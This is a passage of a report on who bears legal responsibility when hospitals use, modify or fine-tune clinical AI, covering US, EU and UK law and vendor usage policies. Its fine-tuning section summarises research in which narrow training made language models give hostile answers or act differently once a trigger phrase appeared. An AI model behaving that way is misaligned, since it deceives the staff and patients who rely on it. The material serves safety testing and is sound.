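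The family would still need to prove causation. If the nurses examined every patient regardless of the alerts, the bad threshold may have made no difference. The claim would be stronger if the hospital had stopped its manual screening when it installed the software.

### Contracts

The developer and the hospital can agree in advance on who will pay. Mello and Guha recommend that developers cover errors in a model's output and hospitals cover poor deployment or misuse. They also suggest minimum insurance and a duty to supply information about validation and auditing. The table lists other terms that would help the imagined hospital.

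| Contract term | Risk to the hospital | What it could negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Doctors take the blame for every bad output | The developer stays responsible for faulty scores and missing warnings |
| Indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses | The hospital pays for the developer's mistakes | Each side pays for its own, with a written definition of misuse |
| Limit on modification | Any adjustment ends the developer's obligations | An approved range of thresholds, and freedom to switch the tool off |
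| Insurance | A small developer cannot pay what it owes | A minimum level of cover |

The definition of misuse matters most. In the imagined case, the patient's score would have triggered an alert at the developer's threshold but not at the hospital's higher one. The developer would call the death a deployment error. The hospital would reply that a model with fewer false alarms would not have needed a higher threshold. A contract could avoid this argument by stating that a threshold chosen after local validation does not count as misuse.

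Mello also advises hospitals to negotiate around disclaimers that shift liability to users and to record exactly which version of a model they run, according to Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024). She thought at the time that hospitals could bargain hard because many vendors wanted their business, but that may be less true of the largest AI companies. Anderson told Newsweek in October 2026 that health systems and frontier labs were in a standoff over who would be responsible for AI agents. The American Medical Association has since proposed dividing liability among doctors, developers and health systems, and its proposal targets vendors' indemnity clauses, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026).

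### Discrimination rules and Colorado's new law

A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, requires hospitals to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they use to support decisions about patients, regardless of the developer's instructions. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare. These duties took effect in 2025, though Chambers calls enforcement under the current administration uncertain. A hospital that used the EDI exactly as Epic advised would still have reason to check it for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, for whom it performed worse in Minnesota.

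Colorado has gone further than most states in setting out what happens when someone modifies an AI system. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the state replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a narrower law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a business can become a developer by deliberately changing a system's intended use so that the system influences important decisions, including healthcare decisions. The original developer can then lose developer status.

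Few hospitals will become developers in this way. The definition leaves out organisations that develop and use a system only internally. Most of the law also does not apply to healthcare providers operating in Colorado, except in employment decisions, or to medical devices under FDA oversight.

Those exemptions do not extend to the section on liability, which divides fault between developer and deployer in lawsuits that allege discrimination under state law. A developer is not liable under this section if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend, document, advertise, configure or agree to by contract. The section also voids contract terms that would make one side pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception for a developer that made the required disclosures and whose deployer departed from the intended use.

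It is unclear how this applies to hospitals, because the exemption for healthcare providers also exempts them from the section that defines "developer" and "deployer". The imagined family's negligence claim would not depend on the answer, because the law preserves existing remedies and complying with it is no defence to a claim under other laws.

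## When does European or British law treat the deployer as the developer?

Under European Union law, a hospital or other deployer that changes a product enough takes over the developer's duties, and may have to compensate injured patients as if it had made the product. The AI Act, the Medical Device Regulation and the Product Liability Directive use different tests for this and take effect at different times. Britain relies more on giving the developer and the hospital separate safety duties from the start. Colorado's new law can also treat a business that changes a system's purpose as its developer, but it exempts most hospitals.

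### The duty to follow the instructions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is normally high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. Ampovska (2026), in *From user to manufacturer*, concludes that this covers most AI devices in clinical use. A sepsis or deterioration alert sold in Europe would very probably be high-risk.

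Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to use them according to the developer's instructions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, lists the other duties. A hospital using such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and check that any input data the hospital controls suits the system's intended purpose. FDA rules place no comparable general duty on American hospitals.

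If a hospital has reason to think that a system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, the Act also requires it to stop using the system and promptly tell the developer or distributor and the national authority. A hospital might have such a reason if it found that its sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases.

Article 26 doesn't list repairing the model as an alternative to stopping its use. Stopping is a sensible precaution if nurses still check every patient by hand, but on a ward that relies on the alerts, it could leave patients worse off until the developer supplies a better version. A hospital that wants to fix the model itself has to consider Article 25.

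### Three ways to become the provider

The Act calls the developer the "provider". Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following.

| What the deployer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A hospital group sells or runs a purchased sepsis model under the group's name |
| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk | A hospital retrains the model in a way its developer never assessed |
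| Changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk | An emergency department uses a general text tool to decide which patients to see first |

A contract can reassign the duties that come with a change of name. The Act gives no such option for the other two.

The definition of a substantial modification has several parts:

Substantial modification = a change after sale or first use + not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment + (an effect on compliance or a change to the intended purpose)

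A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A change that the developer planned for in that assessment is not a substantial modification, even if it alters the model a great deal. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that developers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. The same retraining could therefore make a hospital the provider of one company's model but not of another's, if only the second company's assessment covered it.

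Changes of purpose are harder to classify. The third trigger applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, so it does not cover a certified sepsis model. Using that model for a new purpose makes a hospital its provider only if the new use is a substantial modification, a term whose definition begins with "a change to an AI system". A hospital that uses unaltered software for a new decision has arguably not changed the system. The Act also defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, so a hospital cannot change that purpose by using the system differently. On this reading, the hospital has broken Article 26 but is still a deployer.

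The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the definition mentions purpose separately from compliance. It would be odd if a hospital that changed a system's purpose became responsible only if it also edited the code. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants and then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion. He thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, but the retailer also adds new kinds of data and a feature that analyses videos, so the example does not show whether the change of purpose would be enough on its own.

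A hospital that becomes the provider needs a new conformity assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the hospital does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. That helps someone who replaces one part of a machine. But retraining can change a model's output for any patient, so few of the old accuracy tests would still apply.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

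The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 25 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

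If a developer lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that type of model only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An old sepsis model in a private hospital could therefore stay outside these rules for years, while an improved version might not, so developers have some reason not to improve old models. It is unclear whether retraining by a single hospital would count as a significant design change.

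The original Act already required the first provider and the new one to cooperate. The amendments specify that, where relevant, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

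Such information could be useful to a hospital, but the duty to share it begins only once a deployer has become the new provider. A hospital needs to know about a model's failures before deciding whether to modify the model. The law also protects the first provider's trade secrets.

A developer is exempt from the duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify what form this restriction should take or whether the developer must back it with technical safeguards. The exception suits the maker of a general text tool but is a poor fit for a sepsis model, which is already high-risk when it goes on sale.

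Two further Commission decisions could change how these rules apply to hospitals. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit how parts of the Act apply to those products, including Article 25 but not Article 26. The Commission must also publish guidelines on substantial modification, which Ampovska reports it had not done by July 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released for comment, cover which systems are high-risk, not substantial modification.

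Schnurr wants the missing guidelines to list which changes count as substantial modifications and which do not, and to leave routine updates outside the rules. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members gave input on it. A narrow definition would benefit companies that update their products often. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would limit that benefit.

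### Hospitals that make or alter their own devices

For medical software, Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation gives a manufacturer's obligations to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market, or who modifies it so that its compliance "may be affected". Ampovska explains that this is a lower threshold than the AI Act's, because a possible effect is enough. A European hospital that retrains a certified sepsis model on its own initiative may therefore have a manufacturer's obligations today, two years before the AI Act's rules reach medical devices.

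Under Article 5(5) of the same regulation, a device that a health institution makes and uses only in-house doesn't need the usual certification, but the institution has to meet several conditions.

| Condition | What it would mean for a retrained sepsis model |
|---|---|
| The device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements | The hospital shows that the benefits outweigh the risks for its own patients |
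| It stays within one legal entity | Separate hospital companies cannot pass the model between them |
| A suitable quality management system covers how the hospital makes and uses it | Staff control versions, test each one and can return to the last |
| No equivalent product on the market meets the patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance | The hospital has evidence that the products on sale fall short |
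| The hospital documents the device and publishes a declaration about it | Outsiders can find out that the model exists, and the authorities can ask for the details |
| The hospital reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems | Somebody keeps measuring missed cases and false alarms |

The hospital also must not produce the device on an industrial scale. The regulation's preamble mentions modifying devices as well as manufacturing them, so the route appears to cover a purchased model if the licence allows the hospital to alter it.

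The condition about equivalent products is the most demanding. A silent trial of the purchased model on local patients could provide some of the evidence, which a careful hospital would want anyway, but the hospital would also have to consider competing products. The regulation gives no figure for an appropriate level of performance. Michigan's own deterioration model ranked COVID-19 patients somewhat better than the EDI did, and it is unclear whether a European authority would accept a gap of that size as sufficient.

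On a plausible reading, in-house devices also avoid the AI Act's high-risk class. A medical device enters that class only if the law requires an independent body to assess it, and Article 5(5) removes that requirement. An emergency triage tool could still be high-risk, because the Act lists that use separately.

### Liability for a modified product

The regulations above set out who must make a product safe, while the Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, sets out who must compensate people injured by a defective one. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, which American courts still dispute. Liability is strict, but the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. A court can presume either if the claim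 looks likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. A change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. Making the change technically possible, or failing to forbid it, is not consent. Product safety law determines whether a modification is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the directive applies its own test, under which a modification is substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

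Ampovska argues that a health institution becomes a manufacturer when it transforms the product, for example by retraining the algorithm or modifying the software. In her view, using an unaltered product for an unapproved purpose isn't enough. A patient harmed by such use would have to sue for negligence under national law.

She illustrates this with an imagined hospital that buys a certified system for finding lung nodules on CT scans. The hospital's patients are mostly elderly and at high risk, so the radiology department retrains the system on 5,000 local scans. Six months later, the retrained version misses a nodule in a 72-year-old, whose cancer progresses. Ampovska concludes that the hospital is liable as the manufacturer. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product the modification did not affect, but she treats the defect in this case as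 a bias that the retraining introduced.

One missed nodule does not prove a defect, because every detection system misses some, and the original version might have missed this one too. A hospital that had kept the original could check by running the scan through it. Even if retraining reduced missed nodules overall, though, it would have made the hospital strictly liable for defects in the new version.

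The legal basis for her conclusion is also open to question. She tests the retraining against the General Product Safety Regulation, which mainly covers consumer products, and hospital CT software is not a consumer product. The Medical Device Regulation is the more natural source, and retraining would probably meet its lower threshold, so the result may well be the same. She is also inconsistent about where the boundary lies. At first she requires a physical or digital transformation, but later she includes integrating a system into clinical workflows in ways that alter its "safety baseline". Under that wider test, a hospital that merely sent alerts to different staff could become a manufacturer.

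Although it arose under the old directive, the EU Court of Justice's 2001 ruling in *Veedfald* suggests that public hospitals cannot count on the defence that they are not in business and so never put a product into service in the commercial sense. A Danish public hospital had prepared a faulty fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and the kidney became unusable. The court held that the exemption for non-commercial activity did not protect the hospital's owner, even though public funds paid for the treatment.

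Governments are still writing the new rules into national law. Under Germany's draft from December 2025, anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent becomes its new manufacturer. The European Justice Forum asked for the definition of substantial modification to cover only significant new hazards or increases in risk. Ampovska thinks this request reflects industry's concern that small software updates could bring strict liability. The same concern applies to hospitals, since a small local correction could carry the same liability as a complete rebuild.

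### Britain's paired safety duties

Great Britain has adopted neither the AI Act nor the new directive. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices there under rules from 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. The MHRA advises health professionals to use a device as its manufacturer intended. If they have good reason to use it off-label, the MHRA advises them to assess the risks, record their reasons and discuss the use with the patient. It also warns that modifying a device, or using it for another purpose, may count as manufacturing a new one and may transfer some or all of the original manufacturer's liability.

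This advice suits a surgeon choosing an instrument for one patient better than a hospital running a score on every ward. Staff can hardly discuss an alert threshold with each patient the software monitors, so the hospital has to rely mostly on the risk assessment and the written record.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two standards for that work. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with suitable training, to oversee the process. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, rates each hazard by likelihood and severity, and explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital then does the same for its own site, using the manufacturer's safety case as a starting point. The current texts date from 2018, but NHS England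 has been reviewing them, so a hospital should confirm which version is in force.

The manufacturer of a sepsis alert might list "the model misses a patient" as a hazard and routine nursing checks as the safeguard. A hospital that plans to reduce those checks would have to record that the safeguard is weaker there and find another. The hospital has this duty even if it follows all the manufacturer's instructions, which is an advantage over rules that focus on modification.

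A hospital can fall under both standards. DCB0129's definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that adapts a system before putting it into service, so a hospital that retrains a model would need to prepare the manufacturer's safety case as well as its own. Negligence law and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, rather than the standards, determine who compensates an injured patient, but the Act does not clearly treat software as a product.

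### Four changes to a sepsis model

Suppose a hospital buys a certified sepsis model whose developer recommends alert thresholds between 15 and 40. The table applies the EU rules as they will stand once the AI Act's provisions take effect for medical devices.

| What the hospital does | Does it take on the developer's safety duties? | Is it liable as the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the threshold within the recommended range | No | No |
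| Sets the threshold at 9 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Retrains the model within the developer's plan | No under the AI Act; unsettled under device law | Probably not |
| Retrains the model outside the plan | Probably, though the in-house route may lighten the duties | Probably |
| Uses the unaltered model for a new clinical purpose | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Lowering the threshold to 9 changes how often the system is wrong without changing any code. Schnurr discusses a company that lowers the cut-off in its recruitment software through the vendor's settings menu, but leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The menu allows the change, but that does not prove the developer agreed to it. Ampovska mentions overriding safety parameters as a way for a deployer to become liable as a developer. The hospital could remove most of the doubt by getting the developer's written approval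 for the lower threshold, ideally with an updated assessment.

Of the larger changes, retraining within the developer's plan is the least likely to make the deployer count as the developer. The AI Act does not treat changes that the developer planned and assessed in advance as substantial modifications, an approach similar to the FDA's change control plans. The developer should also remain liable as the manufacturer if it consented to the change. EU guidance from June 2025 leaves open whether such changes still need a new assessment under the Medical Device Regulation.

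Planned retraining of one tool can also make other tools in the hospital less reliable. In another of Schnurr's examples, a developer recalibrates a tool that estimates patients' risk before surgery, as its plan allows. A separate ward alert uses those estimates to set its own threshold for each patient, so the alert becomes less reliable although nobody has changed it. Neither product has undergone a substantial modification, and the Act does not clearly say who should have tested them together.

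If the hospital retrains outside the plan, it could argue that the new version is at least as accurate, so compliance is unaffected. Under the AI Act, it would need thorough tests to support this argument. The argument is weaker under the Medical Device Regulation, where a possible effect on compliance is enough. Even if the hospital meets every condition of Article 5(5), it can still be liable to an injured patient, because that article relaxes safety regulation and does not change the rules on compensation.

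As an example of a new purpose, suppose the hospital uses low sepsis scores to decide which patients can move to a ward with fewer nurses. If the instructions describe the model only as an early warning, this breaches Article 26. The hospital may also become a manufacturer, depending on what counts as changing a device's "intended purpose" under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation. One doctor's decision about one patient seems too small to count, but a written hospital policy comes much closer. Ampovska would treat both as off-label use and leave the patient to sue for negligence. However, a court could disagree with her, because the Product Liability Directive takes its threshold from safety law, and the Medical Device Regulation lists a change of purpose separately from a modification. The hospital could avoid the dispute if the developer agreed to assess the new use and add it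 to the intended purpose.

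## What changes when the tool is a general-purpose language model?

To use a sepsis model for a new purpose, a hospital has to apply its scores to a different decision. A doctor can change the purpose of a large language model, which writes text in response to text, by typing one sentence. The same model can draft a referral letter and then suggest a diagnosis, with no change to its software, settings or users.

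In the earlier notation, the instruction (the "prompt") is part of the input x, and a developer can test only a small sample of the instructions that staff might type. The harm from an error also depends on the task, since a clumsy sentence in a letter takes a minute to fix but a wrong dose can kill. A hospital can describe a sepsis alert with one sensitivity and one specificity at its chosen threshold, but it has to measure a language model separately for each job.

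There are also often two developers. One, such as OpenAI, builds the model, and the other builds a medical product on it and states its purpose. The model can do far more than that statement covers. In February 2026 the MHRA discussed this problem with companies, clinicians and NHS staff in its AI Airlock, a programme for testing medical AI that existing rules don't fit well. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not official policy, notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces.

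The delegates tried to identify medical advice by the wording of the output. They thought "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is weak because a frightened patient may act the same way on either sentence. The delegates also suggested, more soundly, that what a product actually does and the risk it poses should count for more than a disclaimer.

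### What the usage policies allow in medicine

Developers of general-purpose models publish usage policies, which mostly list forbidden uses and conditions on risky ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid automating high-stakes medical actions without human review.

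OpenAI's ban on unlicensed advice used to be broader. The October 2025 version, quoted in CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*, applied to anyone using the service for such advice. The current version is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others. A clinic that gives patients a diagnostic chatbot with no clinician involved would breach the policy, but a patient who asks ChatGPT about her own blood test probably would not. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", so a hospital cannot tell whether a doctor must read every answer or only a sample.

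Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets more specific requirements for diagnosing a condition, changing a treatment, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results for triage. "A qualified person must meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches the patient or anyone acts on it, and the patient must know that AI helped to produce it. The requirements do not apply to drafting and summarising that stop short of a recommendation, or to explaining a diagnosis a clinician has already given.

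These requirements now cover more hospital uses. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from 2025, applied them only to output that consumers see and not to dealings between businesses, so a diagnostic aid for doctors was arguably exempt. The current policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* dates to 12 November 2026, applies them to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make such a recommendation.

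Google is the strictest of the three. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) cover the interface other companies use to build on its Gemini models. The terms bar customers from using it "in clinical practice," to give medical advice, or for any purpose that a medical-device regulator oversees or has to approve. They do not govern direct use of Google's cloud platform, so a hospital that gets a Gemini model there has to read a different contract.

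| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a referral letter for a doctor to check | Allowed | Allowed, normally without the extra requirements | Barred if it counts as clinical practice |
| Suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, who decides | Allowed with appropriate professional involvement | Allowed if the doctor reviews it and the patient knows about the AI | Barred |
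| Tell a patient what dose to take, with no clinician involved | Barred | Barred | Barred |

None of these policies includes an error rate or a description of the patients the model suits. A hospital that complies with OpenAI's policy knows that a professional must be involved, but not how often that professional will have to correct the model. Compliance is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a general-purpose model than for a sepsis alert, whose developer has at least measured its performance on one task.

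### Whisper and invented text

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2022. In the documentation, it recommended against using the model in "high-risk domains", such as decision-making, where inaccuracy could have serious consequences. Like a chatbot, Whisper generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, though its predictions also depend on the audio. During a silence or an unclear passage, it can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

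*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often transcripts contain invented text, using short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about people. Inventions were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech, which is worrying for medicine because ill patients often pause.

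In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language. It said it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. But its tool erased the original recordings, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

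It is debatable whether Nabla's customers went against OpenAI's advice, since a transcript is not itself a decision and a doctor is supposed to check the note. But the next doctor may prescribe from that note, so routine clinical use is hard to reconcile with the advice. The 1% figure does not show how dangerous the practice was, because it comes from interviews rather than consultations, and from Whisper without Nabla's changes. The Associated Press did not report a rate of patient harm.

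OpenAI has since released newer transcription models, including two in March 2025 for which it reported lower word error rates than Whisper's. But OpenAI had released Whisper for anyone to download, so products can keep using it. A hospital that buys a transcription tool today needs to ask which speech model the tool uses, and to ask again after each update.

### How a note-taking tool's scope can widen

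TORTUS, a product used across British healthcare, transcribes a consultation and then has a language model write the clinical note or referral letter. A clinician must review the text before it enters the patient's record. The manufacturer, TORTUS AI, has certified it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, on the basis that it supports documentation and does not replace clinical decisions. The company's tests appear in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The regulator helped shape the questions, but the company ran the tests, analysed the results and wrote its own chapter.

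The company describes two ways such a tool can move towards diagnosis. Its developer may add features, such as suggesting diagnostic codes, recommending guidelines or ordering tests. Or the existing tool may write something that influences care in a way nobody planned. In one test, a note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although the transcript did not support this. A doctor who later relied on the note might not consider an asbestos-related lung disease.

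Users can also use the tool for things outside its purpose. TORTUS has a box for information that nobody said aloud, and a doctor could use it to ask for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. The company used a request like this in its tests.

To measure the drift, software split each note into short pieces and compared each piece with the transcript. A second language model then judged every unsupported piece. It answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the text could lead to a new or different diagnosis, whether it could change a prescription, and whether it could plausibly affect a clinical decision in some other way. One "yes" was enough to count the whole note:

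Drift rate = notes with at least one such piece ÷ all notes

The company tested two controls. The Shell checks the draft note against the transcript and anything the doctor typed, then removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The Context Guardrail screens what the doctor types for requests outside the product's purpose. The simulated consultations all included text typed to provoke the system, while the 580 real ones did not.

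| Controls switched on | Drift rate, simulated consultations | Drift rate, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly helped in both settings. The guardrail helped in the simulations, but the company's statistical analysis found no significant effect in real use. Doctors typed in the box in only about 15% of real consultations, so the guardrail had little to screen. It may still be worth having for the rare doctor who asks for a diagnosis.

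A rate of 39% sounds alarming, but it comes from a small share of the text. Without the controls, an average of 2.9% of the pieces in a real note counted as drift. If a note had 17 pieces, each with an independent 2.9% chance, the probability of at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁷ ≈ 39%

Few of these pieces concerned diagnosis. In the simulations with both controls on, 0.3% of notes contained drift related to a diagnosis, 1% to a prescription and 12% to something else. (The last figure exceeds the 10% reported for all types together, so one of them must be wrong or use a different base.) Much of what the company calls drift is better described as an inaccurate record. The difference matters in British law because a device's class depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, and a mistake does not change that purpose. Both drift and inaccurate records can harm patients, and TORTUS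 AI itself suggests that classifying these tools by intended purpose alone may be insufficient.

The measure also misses two kinds of error. It examines only what is in the note, so a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy can get a perfect score. Both the measure and The Shell also rely on the transcript, so if the speech-recognition step invents a sentence, as Whisper did, that sentence will count as evidence. Catching that error requires the recording, which companies have privacy reasons to delete. Some workshop participants saw recordings as the legal ground truth and thought companies might need to store them.

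The remaining safeguard is the clinician who reviews the note. The workshop's delegates warned of a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians find the tool accurate and gradually stop checking it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions for medical use depend on the same kind of review. A hospital could test how well its staff review notes by measuring how long they spend on each one and how many known errors they catch.

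Delegates wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits, such as disabling diagnostic output in a tool not meant for diagnosis. But they acknowledged that patients who find a regulated product too restrictive may turn to a general chatbot with fewer limits. In response, they said unregulated models should stop giving medical advice. That would be hard to enforce, because the delegates themselves were unsure whether telling someone she is anaemic, as opposed to low in iron, counts as a diagnosis.

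### What further training does to the developer's safety tests

A hospital may also train a language model further on its own records, so that it writes letters in the local style. This is fine-tuning. It adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the hospital's example answers more probable:

Training loss = −Σ log p(example answer, given its prompt)

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum, which is taken over the hospital's examples. If those examples are all discharge letters, nothing in the formula rewards the model for refusing dangerous requests or admitting uncertainty. The developer may have trained the model to do both, and those habits may survive fine-tuning. But the developer tested the model before fine-tuning, so its results can't establish whether they do.

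Research has found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not to mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class on security, so it seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the code writer's intentions. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

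In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice. Even accurate-looking or harmless training data can have odd effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

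A hospital's letters are not deliberately harmful, so training on them is unlikely to have as strong an effect as in the insecure-code experiment, but a smaller effect is quite possible. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary, well-meant training data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than malicious data did. The bird experiment also suggests that if a hospital trains a model on old records, the model's other advice may become dated too.

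*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model's earlier behaviour. But a hospital has to notice the problem before it can fix it, and would miss it by testing only letter-writing.

After fine-tuning, the hospital therefore needs to repeat its tests of both the new task and everything else staff can ask the model to do. This includes testing whether the model refuses unsafe requests, admits uncertainty, gives current advice on conditions absent from the training data, and stays within the product's purpose when someone asks it not to. The hospital should run the tests with its own templates as well as with plain questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues found that a model could behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and that bad answers were more common when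 the requested format resembled the training data. If staff can only reach the model through a product that blocks other requests, the hospital can test less, provided it also tests the blocking.

European law uses a much cruder measure of how far a model has changed. Apart from the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, the Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if:

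computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original

If the compute used to train the original model is unknown, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one in its "systemic risk" class. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Hospitals will almost never reach this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or part of one). Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a hospital fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of letters. The developer used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the hospital about 4.2 × 10¹⁹, which is one 50,000th of the threshold. The insecure-code experiment needed only 6,000 examples. Staying below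 the threshold is therefore no evidence that the old safety tests still apply, though the threshold may be a sensible way to decide who writes a model's documentation.

### Limits that a local test cannot answer

Epic advises hospitals to ignore a sepsis score from the first hour because those scores were too variable. A hospital could check whether this advice suits its patients by collecting its own first-hour scores. Some limits on language models exist for reasons other than performance. Anthropic requires that patients know when AI has helped to produce advice about them, and patients would still have an interest in knowing even if a trial showed that the advice was excellent.

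Restrictions on training are another example. Suppose a hospital wants to train its own small model on thousands of notes written by Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic forbids this without prior authorisation, and OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train substitutes for them. OpenAI says this is because training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, though such a rule also protects its business. Even if the hospital proved that its small model writes better notes, it would still need Anthropic's permission.

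The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department concerned limits of this kind. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human control, while the department demanded every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Measuring how well Claude performs these tasks would not settle who may decide whether it performs them. In February and March, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In August a judge of that court ruled the designation unlawful (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department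 on a separate designation under a different rule, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

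A deployer that objects to such a limit can negotiate, choose another supplier or challenge the limit in court. OpenAI grants some partners case-by-case exceptions, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. A hospital that wants to use Gemini in clinical practice would also need different terms from Google, however well the model did in a silent trial.

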